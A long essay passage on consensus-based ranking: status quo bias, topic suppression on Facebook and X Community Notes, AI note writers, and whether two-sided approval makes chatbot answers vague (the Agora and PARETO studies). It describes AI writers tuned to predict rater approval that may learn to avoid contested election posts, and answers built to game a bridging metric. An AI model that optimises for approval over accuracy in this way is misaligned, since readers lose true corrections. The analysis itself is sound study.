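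In all three cases, the veto would have done the most harm if a system had counted the people who benefited from an injustice as a side. But vetoes can also prevent injustices, so the value of a veto depends on the arrangement it protects. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 used poll taxes and literacy tests to remove most Black voters from the rolls. It could not have passed if Black citizens had been a side with a veto.

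### Ranking without a default

Defenders of consensus targets also reply more generally that a ranking need not have a default. In another discussion published by Liberty Fund (2015), a contributor notes that people can have a veto only if the rules forbid action until everyone agrees. A feed is different because something always fills the top spot.

The reform with approval rates of 0.95 and 0.50 failed the vote, but it scores far higher than the status quo if "keep the old law" is also scored as an output, with approval rates of 0.05 and 0.50. Under the minimum rule, the reform scores 0.50 and the old law 0.05. Under the product rule, they score 0.475 and 0.025.

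Voting theorists call the property behind this result neutrality. As *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* explains, a neutral rule ranks two options only by what voters think of them, not by their labels, so it can't favour an option for being the status quo. The minimum and product rules are neutral when they only rank options, but not when an option must clear a bar and the status quo is the fallback.

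Some systems do set a threshold for agreement. If a fact-checking note on X doesn't reach it, the post stays as it was. A consultation that lists only statements above a threshold may omit a reform, and the government can then leave the law alone. Even a feed with no threshold affects which proposals reach a parliament, where the current law is the default. The reply works best for systems that ask people to rate both the current arrangement and the alternatives.

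The fallback also doesn't have to be the present arrangement. Rae discusses a proposal by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wanted to require unanimity both to raise public spending and to continue it. Under that rule a single objector could end an existing programme. Laws that expire unless parliament renews them work in a similar way. In such cases a veto can threaten the status quo.

### Reforms that both sides already want

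A consensus target might help reform, because politicians sometimes block changes that voters on both sides support. In 2013 a bill to require background checks for more gun sales won 54 votes in the US Senate but needed 60. Polls at the time found that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported such checks. The Senate's rule let a minority of senators block the bill, whereas the minimum rule, applied to voters, would have ranked the proposal highly.

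The usual example of bridging is Taiwan's 2015 consultation on ride-sharing. Uber was connecting passengers with drivers who had no taxi licence, and taxi drivers were protesting. vTaiwan, a project run by volunteers and the government, held the consultation on Polis. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents of Uber, but as they wrote more, some statements won support in both groups. About 95 per cent accepted a statement that the government should use the dispute to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality.

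Organisers took the widely supported statements to a public meeting with officials, taxi representatives and Uber. The government later created a category of taxi that customers could book through an app and that didn't have to be yellow. Uber could operate if it used licensed and insured drivers. The company resisted, and suspended service for about two months in 2017 after heavy fines.

The outcome favoured both reform and existing norms. Taxi companies had to accept new competition and new kinds of service, but the public also wanted the newcomer to follow established rules on licences and insurance. There was no single status quo to protect, because the law did not allow the service but thousands of people were using it. Leaving things alone would have meant either enforcing the ban or continuing to tolerate the breach.

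Taiwan's case shows that a search for agreement can end in a change to the law, but not that the search caused the change. The government already had to settle a visible conflict and had agreed to take part. Ride-sharing was also a new issue on which people could still find common ground, unlike slavery and racial segregation, which were old systems that one side was determined to keep.

### No neutral starting point

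The status quo argument can also apply to the choice of ranking system. Ovadya would ideally have representative panels approve bridging before platforms introduce it. But he argues in a footnote that waiting for their approval "embeds a status-quo bias", because nobody chose the present systems democratically either. He sees no more reason to start from engagement ranking than from bridging.

He denies that any ranking can be neutral. Even a chronological feed affects who succeeds, and letting each user choose a ranking reflects an individualistic idea of what makes a system legitimate.

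This is a good answer to anyone who accepts engagement ranking only because it is already in use. It doesn't settle whether bridging is better, since some options can be better than others even if none is neutral. Ovadya goes further, suggesting that the "most neutral" approach would probably need some bridging, but that claim needs separate evidence about what bridging does.

His argument should also apply to bridging once platforms have adopted it. He accepts that a citizens' panel might choose something else and says this would be democracy working as intended. But he also recommends that governments include bridging in any ranking requirements they write into law. Such a law would make bridging the new status quo, and opponents would have to win a vote to remove it.

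### When is a preference for the status quo a bias?

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Under their reversal test, someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, and that decreasing it would too, needs to explain why the present value is better than anything slightly higher or lower. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

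A Swiss voter in 1959 who opposed both enlarging and shrinking the electorate would have needed a reason beyond tradition to think that an electorate of every man and no women was the right size.

There can be good reasons to keep the status quo. One is the cost of change. Bostrom and Ord mention that the United States might reasonably keep its traditional measurements, even if the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. Another is risk, although uncertainty alone isn't a reason to reject change. If a reform is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 30, rejecting it is sensible caution. If the possible gain and loss were both 20, the uncertainty would give no reason to prefer either course.

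Their double reversal test helps show whether such costs explain the preference. Suppose a town library spends $10,000 a year on 1,000 books, and residents reject a larger budget. Then a paper shortage raises the price of a book from $10 to $12, and residents agree to spend $12,000 so the library can still buy 1,000. When the price falls back to $10, the same budget buys 1,200. If residents now think cutting the budget would be a mistake, they have reason to think the original increase would have been good too.

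The tests are about one person's judgement, so they need care when applied to a group's result. Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, one side wants 40 and the other wants 60. Each side vetoes the other's proposal, so the limit stays at 50 even though nobody thinks it is best and no individual is biased. But if the same raters reject both 40 and 60, they may have a reason, such as the cost of new signs, or they may simply prefer what they know.

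Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment that could help separate these explanations. People chose among several investments, and an option became much more popular when the instructions said they already held it, although switching cost almost nothing. A designer could test a consensus target in the same way by asking raters about the speed limit in an imaginary town. Half would be told that the current limit is 50 and half that it is 40, and all would be told that new signs would cost nothing. If 50 scores higher only when raters believe it is the current limit, the score includes a preference for whatever already exists.

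## Which topics disappear when both sides must agree

A consensus target can change what people see without favouring the centre or the status quo, because it also ranks posts on different subjects against one another. Suppose a feed ranks three posts. Two explain the same change to abortion law, which side 1 supports and side 2 opposes. One explainer is clearer and more accurate, which adds 0.3 to its approval rate on both sides. The third post is an ordinary soup recipe.

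| Post | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | Plain average | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explainer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Poor explainer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Soup recipe | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

The plain average ranks the good explainer slightly above the recipe. The minimum and product rules rank the recipe first, because hardly anyone objects to a soup recipe for political reasons. A better explainer still ranks above a worse one, but even a very good post about abortion can rank below an average post on an uncontroversial subject.

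The size of this handicap depends partly on what the platform asks users. More people on side 2 might call the explainer informative than would say they liked it. Ovadya and Thorburn allow for this, since their version of approval requires only a positive reaction, not agreement. But careful wording can't remove the handicap if people think less of any article whose subject makes them angry.

### Ranking links on Facebook

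Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, examined the effect of bridging on 70 million links shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the websites behind the top-ranked links, but could also push down links about controversial topics.

Both effects may have the same cause. A ranking that uses only approval can't distinguish a website that publishes partisan rumours from many careful articles about abortion or gun control, because each will please one side at most.

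The word "censors" in the title is strong, since ranking a link lower doesn't delete it. But in a long enough feed, few people will scroll down to it.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform may need to consider topic if it wants to keep every topic represented. The simplest way is to rank posts within each topic and give each topic some of the space. If politics gets 4 of the first 20 places, a good political explainer only has to beat other political posts, not recipes.

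Someone then has to justify giving politics 4 places rather than 1 or 10. Allocating places by clicks would bring back some of the incentives of engagement ranking, because outrage about politics would increase its share of places. Allocating them by number of posts would reward whoever posts most.

How topics are defined matters just as much. A post about compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren might count as health, education or politics. If it counts as health, it has to compete with advice on sleeping better. Even within politics, a post about potholes will usually beat one about abortion. Narrower topics reduce this problem, but if each contains only one post, bridging has nothing to rank.

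### How often X shows notes on different subjects

Community Notes applies much the same test to a note about a cryptocurrency scam as to one about immigration, so divisive subjects are at a similar disadvantage, even though notes do not compete for a fixed number of places.

X shows only about one in ten proposed notes. Totals in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the think tank R Street, imply a rate of 9.6 per cent for notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports a rate of 10.85 per cent among 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings, in data that X released in June 2026. It also sorts some of the notes by topic. In the table below, polarization is the average distance of notes from zero on the main axis of disagreement, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as left against right.

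| Topic | Polarization | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.25 | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 0.43 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

A note about a scam is about four times as likely to appear as one about immigration. A keyword search that works best in English assigned the topics. It left 79 per cent of notes unsorted, but those notes appeared at a typical rate of 10.4 per cent.

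Israel and Gaza are an exception, because X shows the fewest notes on this topic even though it divides left and right less than immigration does. Notes on it are also widely spread along a second axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. A second axis barely improved the model's predictions in the 2022 pilot, but in the much larger recent data it reduces the error by 6 per cent, while a third adds almost nothing.

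The second axis matters because left and right can agree about a note that still divides people who trust official sources from people who don't. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly split left and right, X showed 71.5 per cent of those that caused little disagreement on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the more divisive notes may also be less helpful. Adding the missing axis to the model wouldn't necessarily bring these subjects back, because requiring agreement on both axes would make the test even stricter.

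### Elections in four countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes from around the world. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X showed 12 per cent, raters rejected 3 per cent, and the other 85 per cent never received a verdict. They then compared notes about four national elections with all notes from the same weeks.

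| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The rate for election notes was less than half the overall rate in the United States and about a quarter below it in the three European countries. Politics accounted for 65 per cent of the posts on which contributors proposed notes and 77 per cent of all ratings, so contributors were not avoiding the subject.

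The gap may have causes other than disagreement. Angry supporters of a party may write worse notes during a campaign, and quality affects whether notes succeed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that American notes citing professional fact-checkers succeeded 21 per cent of the time. A note can also fail because too few people rate it. X showed 7.8 per cent of notes in Greek script, but Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that the rate would have been 11.7 per cent if those notes had received as many ratings as notes elsewhere. Display rates alone can't separate these causes, so it helps to look at a clearly false claim that drew plenty of notes and ratings.

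### The missing votes in Los Angeles

In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary had contained none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press updates its election results automatically, and one night it added the votes for two of Pratt's rivals a minute before it added Pratt's. Someone took a screenshot during that minute. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either rival.

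DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. X showed none of the notes, although 51 of them said the claim was false and many linked to the county's own results. A federal prosecutor from the Trump administration had also checked the records and called the claim false.

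The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, and an outside tool that separates deadlocked notes from neglected ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can become a veto on a basic fact. One case can't show how often this happens, but here neither poor evidence nor a shortage of raters explains the failure well.

### What the 2026 midterms add

The evidence from the American midterms in November 2026 is less complete. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports that the misinformation watchdog NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as spreading false election claims, while the other 93.1 per cent had none. The missing notes can't all be attributed to disagreement, because some of those posts may never have had a note proposed.

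Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own version of Community Notes, and the midterms were the first nationwide vote since the change. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. About a quarter (1,669) were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context.

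So political notes do get through, but we can't tell how their success rate compares with that of other notes, because Meta publishes only the successful ones. Political notes succeeded as often as the rest if they made up a quarter of all proposed notes, but only a third as often if they made up half. Mantzarlis points out that Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's, which would settle the question.

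### AI writers that aim to pass

People now also use language models to write notes that can pass the test. In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, although human raters still decide which ones appear. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI writers produced half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator also found that the AI writers' topics and languages reflected how their operators had set them up. A few technical choices can therefore affect which subjects get corrections across the platform.

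The largest of these systems is the Community Writer, which X's own team describes in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It tries to predict approval at every stage:

- **Choosing posts.** A model estimates whether a post will end up with a note that X shows. Its training data record whether any writer's note on a post succeeded, and it considers the post's text, its popularity and the author's history with notes. It discards 83 per cent of posts in the largest feed.
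- **Writing.** A version of X's language model Grok, trained further on what people had found helpful, drafts notes alongside a standard version.
- **Rejecting drafts.** Another version of Grok predicts whether raters will approve a draft. A separate check compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
- **Deleting notes.** After submission, software looks at the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. It counts the ratings from each end of the viewpoint axis separately.

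If posts about elections rarely get visible notes, a model that predicts success can learn to skip them, even though none of these stages has an instruction to avoid elections. Raters then see fewer election notes, and the next model has fewer successful ones to learn from.

X's limits on AI writers add to the pressure. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that succeed minus the share that raters reject. A rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. As a rough illustration, a writer whose notes succeeded as often as the average scam note could qualify for 500 a day if raters rejected few of them. A writer whose notes succeeded only as often as the average election note would not qualify for 50.

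Users can work against this tendency by requesting notes. The Community Writer considers every post in the smallest feed, where demand for notes is highest, and applies a more lenient standard to drafts when more people have requested a note. If enough users request a note on a post about an election, the system will at least try to write one.

### How well the AI notes do

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. In each of the main feeds, it succeeded on between 8 and 10.5 per cent of the posts it wrote about. Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of visible notes, counting all writers, grew by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. A subject's share of notes can therefore shrink while the number of notes about it grows. Thirty per cent of posts with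 a visible note had no AI proposal, so human writers still matter, and Miller and colleagues say human notes often do well on fast-moving or subtle subjects.

Purnell reports results by topic for an earlier period, from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0 per cent of all AI notes and 8.9 per cent of all human notes, compared with 15.8 and 5.7 per cent of those on politics. The rate for political notes was therefore about 12 per cent lower than the overall rate for AI writers, a smaller drop than the 36 per cent for people.

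Better wording may explain part of this. Raters cited bias or an argumentative tone in 21 per cent of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 33 per cent for human notes. Miller and colleagues also cite another evaluation in which one AI writer's notes beat the human average after adjusting for each note's exposure to raters.

But AI writers may also choose easier posts. In Purnell's data, they flagged manipulated images or video in 39 per cent of their notes, compared with 13 per cent of notes by people, and a fake photograph of a politician is probably easier to agree on than a claim about a stolen election. The comparison of political notes doesn't correct for this, so it can't show that a language model would do better on the same political posts.

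*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that takes on the difficult subject of American elections. It looks for requests for notes about them, searches for evidence and uses several models to draft and check a correction, which DiResta approves before submission. Some of the bot's problems are unrelated to raters. For example, many local government websites block automated visitors, and officials are too busy on election day to answer every rumour online.

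Raters must also approve the bot's notes, and DiResta found that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee approval. AI systems wrote 13 of the notes about the Los Angeles votes, and those failed along with the human-written ones. A model can learn to avoid sounding partisan, but that doesn't help much when people object to the fact itself.

### The case for holding back

X withholds disputed notes on purpose. The original designers thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one, and a correction that only one side accepts could damage trust in all the others. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, but concludes that the features behind this trust limit what the system can do about polarizing content. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) argues that notes with broad appeal are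 likely to inform people even on contentious topics.

In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers recalls early tests with posts about COVID, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. People said they liked the person who wrote the post but appreciated the correction. This is good evidence that notes can work on divisive subjects once people see them. But the tests used mock-ups, so the notes didn't first have to win enough ratings from both sides.

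Caution makes sense when nobody is sure of the facts. If a false note does four times as much harm as an accurate note does good, X should show a note only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be accurate. When nobody knows who filmed a video from a war zone, strong objections from one side are a good reason to doubt a note about it. X can also show a withheld note later. Purnell explains that X keeps a note with one-sided support open for more ratings, in case people with other views come to support it.

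This argument is much weaker for the Los Angeles claim, because anyone could check the county's figures. One side's objections were very weak evidence of whether the notes were accurate. Objections may not even have to be sincere or widespread to block a note, since Truong and colleagues found in simulations that a small fraction of bad raters can keep helpful notes from appearing.

Withholding a true correction does harm that the platform's error rate for visible notes doesn't measure. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of misleading posts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. No note slowed the spread of the posts about Pratt. Withholding corrections also protects the false claims with the most loyal believers, because nobody defends a claim that neither side cares about.

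Notes on other subjects may make the problem worse. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that warnings on some false headlines make headlines without warnings look more accurate. Readers who get used to seeing notes on scams and fake photographs may assume that an election claim without a note has passed a check.

Ranking within topics is less useful for notes than for a feed, because a feed has to fill its top places and X doesn't have to show any notes. If X had shown the best tenth of election notes, whatever their score, at least one correction about Los Angeles might have appeared. But this would sometimes mean publishing notes that one side rejects for good reason.

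Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the platform chooses how much agreement to require, and they suggest using professional fact-checkers alongside the crowd. A platform could keep the consensus rule for most notes but send professionals the claims that public records can settle, such as vote counts. DiResta acknowledges that many people dismissed professional fact-checkers as biased when platforms relied on them in 2020. Those people might reject the correction about Pratt too, but everyone else who saw the posts would at least have a link to the count.

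## Why approval from both sides can reward bland or hedged answers

Training a chatbot to win approval from both sides may produce answers that stay on the subject but say very little about it. A feed can avoid a divisive subject by showing something else, but a chatbot usually has to answer the question it gets.

Critics call such answers bland, but the word covers four different things. Someone who asks whether to raise the minimum wage could get any of them:

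- **Harmless content** is about something else that nobody minds, such as a video of a puppy.
- **Vague wording** stays on the subject without committing to anything: "The wage should be fair."
- **A hedged claim** says something definite and then weakens it: "A minimum wage of 15 dollars might cost some jobs."
- **A clear two-sided answer** gives the best case for 15 dollars and the best case against it, and leaves the choice to the reader.

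Readers learn nothing about the minimum wage from the puppy video or the vague statement, but they can learn a great deal from the two-sided answer. Whether a hedge is a fault depends on the evidence. If economists are unsure about the effect on jobs, "might" makes the claim more accurate. But the Los Angeles count left no doubt that Spencer Pratt received votes, so "Spencer Pratt may have received some votes" would describe it poorly.

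Ovadya and Thorburn treat the puppy video as a measurement problem, because promoting such videos would increase approval across divides without improving political discussion. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. They also ask what "bridging-bait," or content designed to score well on a bridging measure, would look like. A vague political statement is a good candidate. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest combining approval with other signals that reward deeper content, but leave open which signals to use.

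### Why vagueness wins approval

The statement "The wage should be fair" lets each reader fill in the number, so someone who wants 20 dollars an hour and someone who wants 10 can both approve of it. A proposal for 15 dollars an hour starting in January 2028 gives each of them something to reject.

Suppose 90 per cent of each side approves of a fair wage, 70 per cent of those people accept 15 dollars, and 80 per cent of those who accept 15 dollars also accept the date.

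| Statement | Approval on each side | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wage should be fair | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The minimum wage should be 15 dollars | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| It should be 15 dollars from January 2028 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A plain average would also put the vague statement first, so this weakness isn't unique to consensus targets. But a consensus target can make it worse by lowering the scores of more specific statements that one side dislikes. For example, readers might be so tired of platitudes that only 60 per cent of each side approves of the vague statement. A demand for 20 dollars, with 95 per cent approval on one side and 30 per cent on the other, would then narrowly win on a plain average, by 62.5 to 60. Under the minimum rule it would lose by 30 to 60.

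Some details increase approval because they answer an objection. A shop owner who opposes a 15-dollar minimum wage might accept it if the proposal includes a subsidy for small businesses. A system therefore drifts towards vagueness when it is easier to find a phrase that nobody can object to than a detail that wins people over.

### Measuring quality separately from support

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) gave 44 university students in the United States a similar problem. The students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. A language model used transcripts of interviews with 90 people to predict how strongly each would support a draft. Students could revise a draft and check its predicted support as often as they liked, and those whose proposals won the most support earned a $50 bonus. One group could listen to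 the interviewees explaining their views, while the other saw only how predicted support was distributed.

Ravi and colleagues then scored the drafts with a rubric that ignores support. It gives up to 3 points for specificity (S), 2 for justification (J) and 1 for acknowledging other perspectives (P). Validity (V) is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. The formula is:

quality = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P/1) / 3

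The table applies it to statements like those in the rubric, all of them valid.

| Statement | S | J | P | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wage should be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the minimum wage to 15 dollars | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Raise it to 15 dollars from January 2028 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Raise it to 15 dollars because workers can't afford necessities | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Raise it to 18 dollars, with a tax on the richest 1 per cent to pay for it and stipends for small firms | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

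Predicted support rose from about 50 per cent to between 70 and 75 per cent in both groups. But the students who could hear the interviewees wrote drafts with an average quality of 0.46, compared with 0.35 in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The clearest difference was in acknowledging other perspectives, where the averages were 0.59 and 0.31.

Interviews with 12 of the students suggest how the second group kept up. One student described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Cutting words can also make an answer vague. A student who had heard the interviewees concluded, "the less you say, it seems better". Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that their support score gave students no reason to be specific and may have encouraged them to be vague.

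This is suggestive evidence, but a model predicted the support, and its predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 per cent of the time. The score also measured support across all interviewees and didn't require approval from two sides. And the students did not end up writing platitudes. Their drafts averaged about 1.6 out of 3 for specificity, between naming a direction and giving a definite number or condition.

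A designer could use such a rubric as a filter, ranking by approval only the statements that meet a minimum standard of quality. This would exclude "The wage should be fair." But the rubric checks whether a statement gives a reason, not whether the reason is good, so a precise proposal with a terrible justification could pass.

### Maximum equal approval, formally

Jonathan Stray has proposed defining a neutral AI answer as one with maximum equal approval, which is the most developed consensus target for chatbots. Stray and colleagues define this target in two steps, using s₁(y) and s₂(y) for the approval that an answer y receives from each side.

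1. Keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other.
2. Among those, choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

The order matters, as four imaginary answers show.

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss the issue | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |
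| Argues side 1's case | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Argues side 2's case | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Presents both cases | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it drops out at the first step because both sides prefer the two-sided answer, which then wins.

If the frontier is a continuous line, and each side likes some answer more than the other side does, the frontier must cross the line of equal approval at exactly one point. The minimum rule would pick the same point. Stray and colleagues think continuity is a reasonable assumption because small changes in wording can shift approval slightly. With only a few answers to choose from, the rules can pick different ones. An answer with scores of 0.62 and 0.64 has a smaller gap than one with 0.80 and 0.63, but the second has the higher minimum.

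The definition doesn't include clarity or content. If a vague answer scored 0.72 with both sides, it would displace the two-sided answer from the frontier and count as the neutral one. So the definition excludes evasive answers that people rate poorly, such as most refusals, but it can allow those that both sides rate highly.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They collected 10 questions on each issue, nearly all from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly slanted for or against a policy. Each question got eight answers of roughly 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced.

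For each balanced answer, GPT condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length, added a short opening, and closed with the trade-offs without choosing a side. Half of the balanced answers on each issue began with the case in favour and half with the case against.

The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each considered four issues. For each issue, they first stated their own position, then read one answer without knowing which model wrote it and rated their agreement with seven statements about it. Stray and colleagues published the resulting 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 is an average just short of "agree", not the percentage of people who approved.

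| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best equal-approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

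The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues. It won on 60 per cent of the 20 whether Stray and colleagues compared the gap, the ratio or the minimum. Approval of Grok's default answer was just as even between the two sides on average, but both sides liked it less, and it reached the frontier on only one issue. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

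These results help the case for consensus targets, because the winning answer stated each side's case plainly. The model of opinions along a line would instead predict a winning answer halfway between the two sides.

### Where balance cost the most

Replacing an answer that took the reader's side with a balanced one reduced approval by less than 10 per cent on average, but by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because, they said, there were not two sides to consider.

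Length could also be part of the explanation. The one-sided answer spent about 150 words on its case, whereas the balanced one gave it a short paragraph. But the balanced answer had this disadvantage on every issue, so length can't easily explain why conservatives' approval fell so much more on abortion than on other issues. People who regard abortion as killing may see an even-handed answer as a failure to take the matter seriously.

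Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and a language model sorted the comments from people who strongly liked or disliked an answer. The table shows how often some complaints appeared in comments on strongly disliked answers.

| Complaint | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or boilerplate | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

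False balance means treating two positions as equally good when the evidence or harm is lopsided. All three complaints were most common about balanced answers, but people strongly disliked only 4 per cent of those, compared with 7 per cent of default answers. The boilerplate complaint applied to about 0.7 per cent of all balanced answers and 1 per cent of all default answers.

These figures probably understate how many people found the answers bland. A boring answer is more likely to get a middling rating than a very low one, and the analysis left out comments from people who gave middling ratings, which made up about half of the total. People who strongly liked a balanced answer were also less likely to praise its clarity (72 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for default answers) or its reasoned stance (9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent). One participant liked Grok's answer on gun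 control because it gave a view "without trying to sugar-coat it".

### What the study leaves open

The balanced answer was the best of eight. None of the eight was deliberately vague, and none proposed a specific compromise, such as a minimum wage of 12 dollars with a higher rate in expensive cities. The study therefore can't show whether people prefer a clear two-sided answer to an empty one, or whether they would prefer a well-designed compromise to either.

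The results compare types of answer across ten questions on an issue. They can't show which answer to a particular question is best, because each of the 1,600 answers had about 19 readers on average, split between two sides.

A single survey question divided people into two sides on each issue. For the minimum wage, the question was whether they supported raising the federal rate to 15 dollars. The opponents could include someone who would accept 12 dollars and someone who would abolish the minimum. An answer that pleased one and angered the other might get a middling score from "the opposing side".

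To test the charge of blandness directly, researchers could add a vague answer and a specific compromise to the other eight answers, keep all ten the same length, and score them both for approval and with something like the Agora rubric. If the vague answer received the highest approval, the critics would be right about this target.

### Would opponents keep the answers honest?

In an appendix, Stray and colleagues argue that their target should push models towards accuracy, because they expect people to reject weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other. An answer that satisfies both sides would then have to make a strong and fair case for each. They cite research suggesting that political motives can help crowdsourced fact-checking, since partisans have a reason to look for their opponents' mistakes.

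Requiring approval from both sides plausibly discourages false claims that one side can recognise. If an answer says that a $15 minimum wage has never cost anyone a job, opponents of that wage will probably object. But people can object to true claims too. Suppose a two-sided answer scores 0.70 with each side, and adding an accurate statistic would raise one score to 0.73 and lower the other to 0.62. If the goal is high and equal approval, it is better to leave the statistic out. A writer could instead hedge the statistic until the second side stopped objecting, or add an equally awkward fact for the first side, if there is one.

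Stray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. They present the link between approval from both sides and accuracy as a hypothesis for future research. Their study covered questions of policy and values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, but not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They defend this choice by arguing that most controversies mix facts with values, and that many factual disputes are really about which sources to trust.

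The failed corrections about the Los Angeles vote count are evidence against relying on opponents to protect the truth. Vague statements create a different problem because they contain no facts for a hostile reader to correct.

### Is fair inclusion different from agreement?

The definition was stricter when it first appeared. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may also include others. He compared this with Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

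This wording lets people say that an answer includes their view even if they disagree with the rest of it, and it should also penalize vague answers. "The wage should be fair" may be hard to disagree with, but it doesn't include the case for 20 dollars or the case for 10.

The PARETO study gives some evidence on whether people distinguish between an answer that includes their view and one they approve of. Its seven statements included "This AI response includes my view", "This AI response is fair", one about approval, and others about bias, trust and the quality of the summary. Ratings on all seven rose and fell together, and Stray and colleagues conclude that they measure one underlying attitude. This makes it harder to argue that the right question will separate inclusion from approval.

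The attitude behind these ratings is not necessarily agreement. None of the statements was about whether people agreed with the answer, and answers that argued against a reader's side still averaged 0.47 or 0.48, just below neutral. Those scores should have been much lower if people had simply rated their agreement. The comments also suggest this. Among people who strongly liked a balanced answer, 10 per cent mentioned that it agreed with them, while 40 per cent praised it for being impartial even where they disagreed.

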